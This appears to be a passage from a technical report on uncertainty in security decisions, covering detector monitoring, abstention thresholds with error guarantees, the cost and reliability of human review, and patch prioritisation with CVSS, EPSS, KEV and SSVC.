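Anyone can try to influence a forecast's public inputs, such as online discussion and published attack code. Someone could promote a harmless flaw with posts and fake attack code to waste defenders' time, or keep a working attack private to keep the score low. If a score rises suddenly because of one kind of public signal, and no attacks have been recorded, the rise deserves a closer look before a team rearranges its work.

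### Monitoring a model in use

Some statistics are available as soon as a model makes its predictions: the distribution of scores, the share of cases with each predicted label, the distance from the training data and the rejection rate. In Barbero and colleagues' test on Windows malware, the rejection rate rose when many unfamiliar programs arrived in the sixth month, and errors among the accepted predictions did not increase. Average confidence is a poor warning sign, since Qwen2.5-Coder's average confidence barely fell on unfamiliar code.

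*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes, as future work, tracking entropy or calibration error over a sliding window of recent predictions. When the statistic indicates a shift, the system would send unfamiliar findings to a language model. If the shift detection were too sensitive, it would trigger this slower check constantly, but if it were not sensitive enough, miscalibrated decisions would continue.

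Some changes do not show up in scores or inputs. If the chance of exploitation for a group of flaws rises from 1% to 3% while their features stay the same, their scores do too, and a team can detect the error only from outcomes. The most direct statistic is again the ratio of observed to predicted events, which is 3 in this example. A team should calculate it for each major project or product as well as for each range of scores, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

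It takes time to learn whether code is vulnerable. Suppose a detector's scores imply that 100 of last quarter's functions are vulnerable, and people have found 20 so far. The detector may have predicted five times too many, or the other 80 flaws may still be undiscovered. It helps to compare groups of functions at the same age. If the detector predicted 100 for the previous quarter too, and people had found 40 of those flaws by the same age, something has probably changed, though it may be how hard people looked. Forecasts of exploitation can be checked after 30 days, but an attack that no sensor records is still counted as no attack.

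The team never learns other outcomes, because reviewers examine the functions that a detector flags and rarely those it passes. It therefore learns about false alarms but not false-safe errors. Checking a random sample of passed functions would reveal some of these errors, but this is slow when flaws are rare. With 100 checks a month, a team should expect to find one flaw if 1% of passed functions are vulnerable and two if the rate has doubled to 2%. It would find at most one flaw in 74% of months at the lower rate and in 40% of months at the higher, so a single month is weak evidence of whether the rate has changed. Over a year, the expected totals are 12 and 24, and the team can usually tell the two rates apart.

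## When should a system act alone, and when should a person decide?

Even a detector that is wrong on a third of functions may be reliable on some of them. Selective prediction lets the model decide those cases alone and defers the rest to a person or a further test. As *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) explains, El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the basic trade-off in 2010: the more accurate the model's decisions have to be, the fewer cases it can decide alone.

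### Choosing a threshold

A team first decides which error it most needs to prevent. For a gate that releases code, this is usually a vulnerable function labelled "clean". The team then sets a limit on the accepted-set risk, for example one vulnerable function in every 100 released without review. It tries several confidence thresholds on labelled validation data and picks one that meets the limit. Finally, it measures the error rate once, on labelled data not used for training, calibration or choosing the threshold.

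The final check needs data the team hasn't used before, because the best of many results is partly due to luck. If a team tests 20 detectors on 100 functions each, and every detector has a true error rate of 2%, there is a 94% chance that at least one makes no errors. The effect is smaller for thresholds tested on the same data, because their results overlap, but the best threshold still tends to look better than it is. If the final check fails, the team needs new data for the next attempt.

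Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend checking accepted-set risk separately, because neither good calibration nor a good ranking guarantees that it is low.

A team can also train a model to decline uncertain cases instead of applying a threshold to a finished model. For language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

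### When a review is worth its cost

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading the cost of errors against the cost of rejecting cases. In the rule's simplest form, an error costs 1, a review costs d, and the reviewer is always right. The system should then decide alone when its probability of being wrong is below d. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should defer every prediction with less than 90% confidence.

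For the gate in the earlier example, a false alarm costs C = $1,000 and a miss costs L = $19,000. Suppose a review costs R = $100. Review is the cheapest option when R is less than both pL, the expected cost of letting the code through, and (1 − p)C, the expected cost of blocking it:

R/L < p < 1 − R/C.

The gate should therefore release functions whose probability of being vulnerable is below 0.5%, block those above 90%, and send the rest to a reviewer. At a probability of 5%, releasing and blocking both have an expected cost of $950, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

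Real reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer misses a share m of vulnerable functions and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones, the expected cost of a review rises to R + pmL + (1 − p)fC. Review is then the cheapest option when

(R + fC) / ((1 − m)L + fC) < p < ((1 − f)C − R) / ((1 − f)C + mL).

If reviewers miss 20% of flaws (m) and wrongly block 10% of safe functions (f), the range of probabilities in which review is the cheapest option shrinks from 0.5–90% to 1.3–17%. The upper limit falls so far because missed flaws are expensive. When a function has a 50% probability of being flawed, blocking it costs $500 on average, while reviewing it costs $2,050, of which $1,900 comes from flaws that the reviewer misses. An organisation with fallible reviewers should therefore let the gate automatically block many functions that look uncertain.

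This calculation assumes that reviewers err equally often at every score. But the gate defers the functions the model is uncertain about, and if reviewers also make more mistakes on those functions, review helps less than the formula implies.

### How much evidence a strict limit needs

If a system accepts n cases and makes no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 5%. With 300 cases the bound is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single error increases the number of cases needed to reach the same bound by more than half.

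| Errors found | Accepted cases needed for a 1% bound | Accepted cases needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Only accepted cases count towards the error bound, so a system that accepts 60% of functions needs 500 labelled functions to obtain 300 accepted ones. The most confident 5% of predictions on the Devign test set comprise only 137 functions, so the error bound would have been 2.2% even if all of them had been correct.

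Wrong labels can make it impossible to show that a detector meets a strict error limit. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 cases, and adding more data with the same share of wrong labels will not bring the upper bound on its error rate down to 0.1%.

A strict limit also forces a model to defer a minimum share of cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this share, which for predictions that are simply right or wrong is

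(μ − α) / (1 − α),

where μ is the model's overall error rate and α is the limit. The formula describes the best case, in which every deferred prediction would have been wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a language model that finds names in text has an error rate of 24%, so it must defer at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% limit. CodeBERT was wrong on 36.7% of the Devign functions and would have to defer at least a third of them to meet a 5% limit. In practice it would have to defer far more, because its confidence ranks errors poorly.

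### Thresholds with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold and proving that it is safe can be a single procedure. In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, proposed one that works with any uncertainty score:

1. Fix a list of K thresholds before looking at the outcomes.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases it accepts and the errors among them.
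3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ/K.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most cases among those whose bound is at or below the limit α. If no bound is low enough, report that the limit is unattainable.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose true error rate is within the limit. Dividing δ by K corrects for testing K thresholds. With 20 thresholds and δ = 5%, each bound must hold with 99.75% probability, so a bound of 1% requires about 600 error-free cases instead of the 300 needed for a single threshold.

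Step 3 can use an exact bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate at which seeing so few errors would still be plausible. The values in the table above are examples. Hoeffding's formula is simpler but gives a much looser bound. For 300 error-free cases, it gives 7%, while the exact bound is 1%.

Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on question answering, not code. They tested seven language models and used the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers as the uncertainty score. On one set of common-sense questions with a 5% limit, Qwen2.5-14B, which was wrong on 17% of all questions, could answer 66% of them. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was wrong on 27%, could answer 39%. For Vicuna-13B, which was wrong on 35%, 86 of 100 random splits of the data gave no acceptable threshold. The detectors tested on Devign were wrong at least 35% of the time, so a 5% limit would probably let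 them decide very few cases.

In the 14 splits that gave a threshold for Vicuna-13B, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 5.5%, above the limit. The guarantee allows for some of this because it covers all runs, including those that return no threshold. When a limit is barely attainable, the few calibration sets that pass tend to be ones on which the model happened to do unusually well. A team that tries many models and deploys the only one that passes therefore has reason to be suspicious of the result.

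Dong and Shinnou also dropped the correction for trying many thresholds in their experiments. They justify this with a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Their algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the largest threshold that passes, so the proof does not cover it.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a related method and gives an exact counterexample. As the threshold loosens, each additional correct prediction lowers the observed error rate and each wrong one raises it, so the rate can drop back below the limit by luck. Choosing the largest threshold that passes favours thresholds that passed this way.

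Their remedy starts with a stricter threshold already shown to be safe and searches only a little beyond it. This can be very cautious. With a 5% limit, 1,000 calibration cases, and a safe threshold that accepts 40% of cases with a 2% error rate, one of their bounds allows the search to consider only the next 10 cases. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and does not apply to each threshold separately.

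All these guarantees, like those of conformal prediction, can fail when the code changes or an attacker adapts, because new cases are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) recomputes a bound on the risk among accepted cases over a moving window of recent cases. This helps only if the true labels for those recent cases arrive soon enough, and for vulnerable code they may take years.

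A system can defer uncertain cases to a second automated check before involving a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends a language model's uncertain verdicts to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. This reached verdicts on more cases than abstaining immediately, and the observed error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration tested. For code, the second stage could give the detector the calling functions or try to reproduce the flaw before a person reviews it.

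### What a limit on overall error can hide

When vulnerable functions are rare, a system can have a low error rate and still miss many of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a system releases 5,000 functions without review, 40 of them vulnerable. Its error rate on released functions is 0.8%, within a limit of 1%, but it let through 40% of the vulnerable functions. Releasing 5,000 functions at random would have let through about 50 vulnerable ones.

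A team that cares about missed flaws therefore needs a second limit, on the share of all vulnerable functions that the system releases. To show that this share is below 1%, the team needs to test the system on about 300 vulnerable functions and find that it releases none of them. If only 1% of functions are vulnerable, finding 300 means labelling about 30,000 functions chosen at random. Collecting known vulnerable functions is quicker, but the flaws that people have already found may be easier to detect than the rest.

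### A simulation of routing code to analysts

*Expert-in-the-Loop Systems with Cross-Domain and In-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Farr, Talty and colleagues, 2025) simulated a policy of this kind. GPT-4o labelled 1,096 Python functions, about 10% of which were vulnerable. The confidence score was the difference between the log probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. The policy quarantined functions labelled vulnerable with high confidence, put those labelled clean with high confidence into use, and sent the rest to an analyst.

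The model received either no examples, ten examples covering various kinds of flaw, or two examples of the kind of flaw in question. The table gives the F1 score after the analyst's review. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for functions sent to the analyst at random and the second for those with the lowest confidence. The last column covers only 606 functions.

| Share reviewed | No examples | Various flaws | Same kind of flaw |
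|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.93 |

The model's confidence helped to choose which functions to review when the model was given examples, but did no better than random choice when it was not. Routing by confidence is therefore pointless unless the score has been shown to separate errors from correct predictions.

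Much of the improvement comes from the analyst, who is always right in the simulation. Even reviewing a random half of the functions raised the F1 from 0.18 to 0.59. Farr and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect analyst gives an upper limit on performance, and that their thresholds are arbitrary.

The results also do not show how many vulnerable functions went straight into use. An F1 of 0.77 could come from a system that catches every flaw but raises many false alarms, or from one that releases 37% of the vulnerable functions. (Farr and colleagues describe the measure as an average over both labels, but such an average could not be as low as 0.18 for a model with the high accuracy they report. The figures are therefore probably ordinary F1 scores for vulnerable functions.)

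### What analysts do with a model's verdict

The best evidence on real reviewers comes from a trial on phishing emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent sold by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Each of 167 professional security analysts judged 25 reported emails. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group had the same queue but did not see the verdicts.

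The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono reversed some verdicts and gave plausible reasons for the reversed ones. He told the second group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The table gives the share of emails on which analysts reached the same conclusion as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
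|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts could easily be due to chance. But a wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed, even though they knew that 1 in 20 such verdicts was wrong. Part of the increase may come from the order of the queue, because these emails appeared among others that the agent had also judged harmless.

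If code reviewers behaved the same way, reviews would be less useful in the cases where the gate depends on them most. In the earlier cost example, raising the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 46% narrows the range in which review is worthwhile from 1.3–17% to 1.9–8.3%.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless without human review, as the product already does. Whether that is right depends on how the harm from missed malicious emails compares with the burden of review and false alarms. If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, and the agent finds 96 of them and raises 24 false alarms, it judges the other 880 harmless, including 24 malicious ones. At the rates in the trial, analysts who reviewed those 880 and saw the agent's verdicts would catch 13 of the 24 malicious emails and wrongly flag about 120 harmless ones.

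At 1.8 minutes per email, this would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each malicious email caught. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they are consistent only if they are minutes.) Many organisations would prefer to save those two hours, but one whose staff can authorise large payments might not.

Bono also reports that closing these emails automatically does not reduce protection. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts who saw its verdicts caught 70% under this policy, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and adjusting for experience reduced it to 4 points, but the groups were too small to rule out a loss of several points.

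Given the trial's results, a team that audits a random sample of passed functions should hide the model's verdict from the reviewers. Otherwise, they may miss the errors the audit is meant to find.

### Does showing confidence help?

Bono gave analysts average accuracies, not a confidence score for each email. Rajhans (2026) tested confidence scores for individual alerts in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated security alerts, each with an AI recommendation. Each participant used four different displays, with four alerts on each.

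| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Participants made the worst decisions when they saw only the system's confidence, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Adding an optional reason raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and took less than a second longer. But less experienced participants sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

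The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether a confidence bar is better than no explanation. It is also small, with 96 decisions for each display, and Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, calls the recommendations preliminary. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) simulates the effect of better-matched confidence signals but leaves a planned experiment with 40 people to future work. Even less is known about how confidence scores affect people who review code for vulnerabilities, because these studies used emails and network alerts.

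Rajhans recommends ranges and explicit warnings over labels such as "high risk", but the experiment did not compare these options, since all its confidence displays used continuous scales. The choice between a number, a range and words therefore has to depend mainly on what each can convey.

A single probability can be compared with a cost threshold, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A score means 90% whether 9 of 10 past predictions at that score were right or 900 of 1,000 were. The 95% range is 55% to nearly 100% in the first case and 88% to 92% in the second, so a reviewer who saw the range would know not to rely on the 90% in the first case. Words are quick to read, but one analyst may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. If the cost threshold is 75%, they will act differently on the same prediction, so a team that uses words should print the number beside them.

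### Too many alarms

Axelsson expected security officers to stop trusting a system that was usually wrong. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion detection systems are false, and notes that there are few quantitative experiments on analysts. *Hacking The Human* describes a related problem, the prevalence effect, in which people become worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer, even after accounting for its rarity. An attacker might exploit this by keeping real attacks rare.

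When a larger share of alarms is false, an analyst's precision (the share of confirmed alarms that are real) falls even if their judgement is just as good. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones. If half the alarms are false, precision is 80%. If 86% are false, it drops to 39%. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) was designed around these two false-alarm rates. It measured the share of real attacks that people detected and the time they took, as well as precision, which makes it possible to distinguish worse judgement from this arithmetic effect.

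If a system removes only cases that are almost certainly harmless, real flaws make up a larger share of what reviewers see. But if it defers too many cases, people start looking for ways to silence it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to detection rules to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. Each exception is in effect an automatic "safe" verdict, so it should have an expiry date and be included in the audit sample.

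Automation can also do the work that precedes a decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that two researchers built while working in a security team. Analysts there repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, but their decisions depended on knowledge of the organisation. The assistant therefore collects the evidence and drafts a report, and the analyst decides. This saves time even when the model's confidence is too unreliable for it to act alone. However, Bono's results suggest that a draft should present the evidence before any conclusion.

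### Actions that can be undone

The confidence a system needs before acting also depends on the action. An action that is easy to undo wastes little when the case is harmless, so it can have a low confidence threshold. The table applies Elkan's rule, which sets the threshold at waste / (waste + saving), to invented figures for a program that may be malicious or under attack.

| Action | Wasted if harmless | Saved if dangerous | Threshold compared with doing nothing |
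|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | $10 | $990 | 1% |
| Quarantine that can be lifted | $1,000 | $15,000 | 6.3% |
| Permanent deletion | $60,000 | $20,000 | 75% |

These thresholds change when the system can choose among the actions. Compared with quarantine, deletion saves an extra $5,000 if the program is dangerous but wastes an extra $59,000 if it is harmless, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 92%. By the same comparison, quarantine becomes better than logging at 6.6%. The system should therefore do nothing below 1%, add logging between 1% and 6.6%, and quarantine the program between 6.6% and 92%. It should delete the program only above 92%, and few of the models described so far could support such a high probability with evidence.

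Quarantine also gives a person time to review a program. If the program has a 30% chance of being dangerous, the system can isolate it at once and a person can decide an hour later. But if nobody reviews it, the quarantine stays in place and costs as much as a shutdown, so the $1,000 in the table should include the expected cost of delay when the review queue is long. Some effects cannot be undone, such as a hospital postponing treatment while a server is offline.

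Releasing code can be harder to reverse than blocking it. A team can unblock a harmless change within minutes, but it cannot recover data that attackers have already copied. Releasing code without review should therefore require much stronger evidence than blocking it. Farr and colleagues' simulation automated both decisions using the same confidence score, but in practice each would need its own threshold. Releasing a change to a few test machines first limits the harm from a wrong release and so lowers the confidence required.

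An action that is easy to reverse on one machine may be hard to reverse on a thousand. If a faulty update makes a model flag the same harmless library on every machine, automatic quarantine could stop work across the whole company. A cap on automatic actions per hour limits this damage. Once the system reaches the cap, a person should decide whether it may continue.

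## How should an organisation decide what to patch under uncertainty?

The flaws on a company's patch list certainly exist, so the company has to weigh the cost and disruption of patching each one now against the risk of waiting. Most organisations follow one of four policies: they patch all flaws above a chosen severity score, all flaws above a chosen probability of exploitation, all flaws that attackers have already used, or those that a decision tree marks as urgent.

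### Four policies and the best case for each

A severity cut-off usually means patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. This rule captured 82% of exploited flaws in FIRST's comparison. It needs no data about attackers, so it also covers products that no sensor monitors. It suits an organisation that has few flaws to patch or could suffer very large losses. The drawback is the workload, because more than half of all scored flaws reach 7. The rule also needs a default for flaws without a score. CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026) reports that NIST now adds scores to only some of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database.

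An organisation can set a probability threshold and patch every flaw whose EPSS score exceeds it. This concentrates effort on the flaws that attackers are likely to use. It works best when all patches cost about the same and all attacks would do similar harm, because one threshold then suits every flaw. It works least well for the newest flaws, which may not have a score yet. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities on 9 July 2024 and found no EPSS score for 142 of them, probably the ones Microsoft had disclosed that day.

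An organisation can start by patching the flaws in KEV, using evidence of attacks instead of a forecast. The list is short, and a manager can easily justify the work. But CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have started using it, so this policy does not protect the first victims.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, replaces scores with questions. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four:

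- Is there no known attack, a public demonstration of one, or active exploitation?
- Can attackers automate the exploit?
- Would an attack give partial or total control of the software?
- Is the impact on the organisation's mission and on public well-being low, medium or high? It is high if the system is essential to the mission or if an attack could do irreversible harm to people.

Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four labels. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring, "Attend" means patching sooner than normal, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible.

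SSVC's main advantage is that it takes the organisation's own situation into account and shows the reasons for each label. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 were in KEV. The scores that Koscinski and colleagues report imply these labels for them:

| Mission and well-being impact | Track | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Five of these flaws can wait for the normal schedule on an unimportant system but need an immediate patch on an essential one. Koscinski and colleagues ran the tree for all three levels because they did not know whose systems were at risk. A team that is unsure of any answer can likewise run the tree with each plausible one. If they all lead to the same label, the uncertainty does not affect the decision.

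SSVC's labels are coarse, though. At high impact, a list of the 20 most urgent Microsoft flaws grew to 279 once it included ties. SSVC's decision tree also ignores the cost of the patch.

### Anthropic's advice and CISA's deadlines

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) combines two of these policies by recommending that organisations patch everything in KEV immediately, and then everything above "a chosen EPSS threshold". It also recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and other vulnerabilities within days. The reason it gives for these deadlines is that AI models are good at using a published patch to work out how to attack machines that do not have it yet.

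Anthropic does not name a threshold. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* bases the threshold on the team's capacity or its tolerance for risk, but these are different criteria. If the number of findings grows tenfold, as Anthropic expects, a team that always patches the 200 highest-scoring flaws would have to raise its threshold and leave unpatched some flaws it would have patched a year earlier. A threshold based on costs would stay the same, and the growing backlog above it would show that the team needs more staff or more automation.

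CSO Online quotes two objections to the advice. Aaron Weismann, security chief at the hospital group Main Line Health, points out that immediate, automated patching is difficult on old equipment, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for patching such machines. Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare, which sells security services, calls EPSS outdated because attackers now need only minutes to exploit a flaw. He is right that a score updated once a day cannot warn of an attack that comes within minutes, but he also describes EPSS as relying on 30 days of historical data, when 30 days is the period it forecasts.

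CISA does not use EPSS to set patching deadlines for US agencies. Its June 2026 directive, *BOD 26-04*, which uses the four factors described earlier, replaced two older sets of rules. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents the directive as a tree of four questions with two answers each, and the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to four deadlines. These are 3 days, 14 days, 60 days and the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.

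CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its machine is exposed to the outside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that a deadline can change if the facts change, for example when an agency takes a machine off the internet. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies have 180 days to comply. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

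The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Under CISA's rules, two flaws that are not in KEV, one with an EPSS score of 60% and the other 0.1%, have the same deadline if the other three answers match. Anthropic's rule would treat them differently, but it makes every KEV flaw urgent, whereas CISA also considers the machine's exposure.

### How far the systems disagree

Koscinski and colleagues scored the Microsoft flaws with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a research model that uses a flaw's description and the history of the affected product. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems, though ties extended the CVSS list to 198 entries and the SSVC list to 279. Four unrelated lists of these sizes would share about three flaws, so the agreement was hardly better than chance.

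Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. These values overstate the disagreement, because each scale was divided into bins of equal width before the comparison. Nearly all EPSS scores fall into the lowest bin and most CVSS scores into the higher ones, so the two systems could rank every flaw identically and still have a kappa near zero. Rank correlations avoid this problem, and they were weak to moderate between CVSS and EPSS.

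Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, scored 592 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. They compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a threat score from Lockheed Martin, which employs some of the researchers. EPSS and IronMiner ranked the flaws similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with the other three, partly because 621 of its 659 labels were "Track", which left few differences in rank to compare. Even two versions of CVSS differed by 1.5 points on average, and by 5.7 points for one flaw.

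The lists that Martinuz and Ceravolo drew up for 2025 show a similar pattern. CVSS and EPSS each selected 1,919 flaws, and 268 were on both lists, compared with about 96 expected by chance. A team that switched from one system to the other would still have replaced 86% of its list.

### Does chaining the systems help?

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) proposes a rule that selects a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. The paper applies the rule to 28,377 CVEs published over 13 months, 90 of which security companies had publicly reported as exploited. The numbers of flaws in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

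| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws captured | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 16,182 | 81 of 90 | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | about 900 | 44 of 90 | 4.9% |
| In KEV | about 105 | 78 of 90 | 74.3% |
| Chained rule | about 850 | 77 of 90 | 9.1% |

In Shimizu and Hashimoto's results, KEV alone did better than the chained rule on both measures, with an eighth of the work, although they emphasise that the chained rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS. Adding EPSS to KEV captured 7 more exploited flaws, and the CVSS filter then removed 8. Shimizu and Hashimoto consider two of those removals questionable, including a flaw that attackers could reach over the network without logging in. Exactly 48 flaws were captured by one of KEV and EPSS but not the other, and Shimizu and Hashimoto misreport this as the number that the combination found and neither captured individually.

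However, the test favours KEV. Shimizu and Hashimoto used the catalogue as it stood at the end of the 13 months, when CISA had already listed most of the exploited flaws. A team deciding on the day a flaw was published would not have had those listings. Public reports of attacks also tend to cover the same flaws as KEV and miss many of the attacks that EPSS forecasts. The study therefore does not show that KEV alone is enough, but it also gives no support for choosing the chained rule over KEV.

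VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* nevertheless presents the 18-fold gain and the 85.6% capture rate as a "validated result". It also recommends a different rule, since it calls for patching KEV flaws within hours whatever their CVSS score. The 8.8% threshold comes from research on an older version of EPSS.

### What disagreement tells a decision-maker

These systems can disagree without any of them being wrong. A flaw can have a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.5% chance of exploitation, and both numbers can be accurate, because one measures severity and the other likelihood. The disagreement also doesn't show that the 0.5% is uncertain. But if two models estimated the chance that a flaw would be exploited within 30 days, and one gave 2% and the other 20%, at least one would be missing something relevant, and a team would have reason to investigate.

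Agreement between these systems is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share information. EPSS uses CVSS data as an input, and Lockheed Martin built IronMiner to predict which flaws are in KEV, so a flaw's high scores on all of them are not independent evidence.

Because the scoring systems disagree, the choice of system largely determines which flaws a team patches. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores, since an average measures none of the things that the individual systems measure. Hellsten and colleagues propose combined scores but have not tested them. One multiplies the CVSS score by a number assigned to the SSVC label and by (1 + EPSS). A flaw with a 90% chance of exploitation then scores less than twice as high as an otherwise identical flaw with a 0.9% chance, although its expected loss is 100 times as high. Multiplying the probability of exploitation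 by the loss it would cause avoids this distortion.

### Working through a queue

Suppose a company is deciding whether to patch each of three flaws. All the figures are invented. For each flaw, p is the probability that attackers will successfully use it against this company in the next 30 days, L is the loss if they do, and C is the cost of the patch. The patch would prevent the whole loss, so the net benefit of patching is pL − C and the break-even probability is C/L.

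| Flaw | Probability | Loss | Patch cost | Expected loss | Net benefit | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | 10% |
| B | 2% | $5,000,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 0.4% |
| C | 1% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | 2% |

Ranking by probability puts A first, but ranking by net benefit puts B first and A second, and drops C. A team that patched only flaws with a probability above 10% would fix A and miss B, which is worth more than five times as much.

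A single probability threshold cannot always give the right decisions. A threshold of 1.5% works in this example, but if B's probability fell to 1%, the same as C's, no threshold could separate them, even though patching B would still be worth $30,000 and patching C would still lose $1,000.

An organisation that drops C now can still patch it later. If the next scheduled update is 30 days away and patching C as part of it costs only $500, the patch will be worth installing then, as long as the monthly risk is still 1%. The same reasoning supports CISA's longest deadline, the next scheduled upgrade.

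### When the range matters

Suppose the team thinks the true probability for B could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 5%, with an average of 2%. Patching would lose $10,000 at 0.2% and gain $230,000 at 5%. The break-even of 0.4% is inside the range, so the right decision depends on the true probability. For A, even a range from 20% to 60% would stay above the break-even of 10%, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

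If the team has to decide about B now and wants the lowest expected loss, only the average probability matters. The expected loss is the probability times $5 million, so its average over the range is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. This is the same as if the 2% were certain, so the team should patch.

The average can differ greatly from the most likely value. Suppose there is a 62.5% chance that the true probability is 0.2% and a 37.5% chance that it is 5%. The average is 2%, but the most likely value, 0.2%, is below the break-even probability. A team that used the most likely value would leave B unpatched and accept an expected loss of $100,000 to save $20,000.

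The range matters if the team can investigate before it decides. With the same invented chances, an investigation that revealed the true probability would save $10,000 in the 62.5% of cases where patching is a mistake, so it is worth at most $6,250, whereas for A it would be worth nothing.

The company also remains exposed while the team investigates. If the true probability is 5%, each day of delay costs an expected $250,000/30, or about $8,300. That case has a 37.5% chance, so the overall expected cost is $3,125 a day. Two days of delay cost the full $6,250, so an investigation that takes longer is not worthwhile even if it is free. The team should either get an answer quickly or patch B at once. A temporary measure, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, would give it more time.

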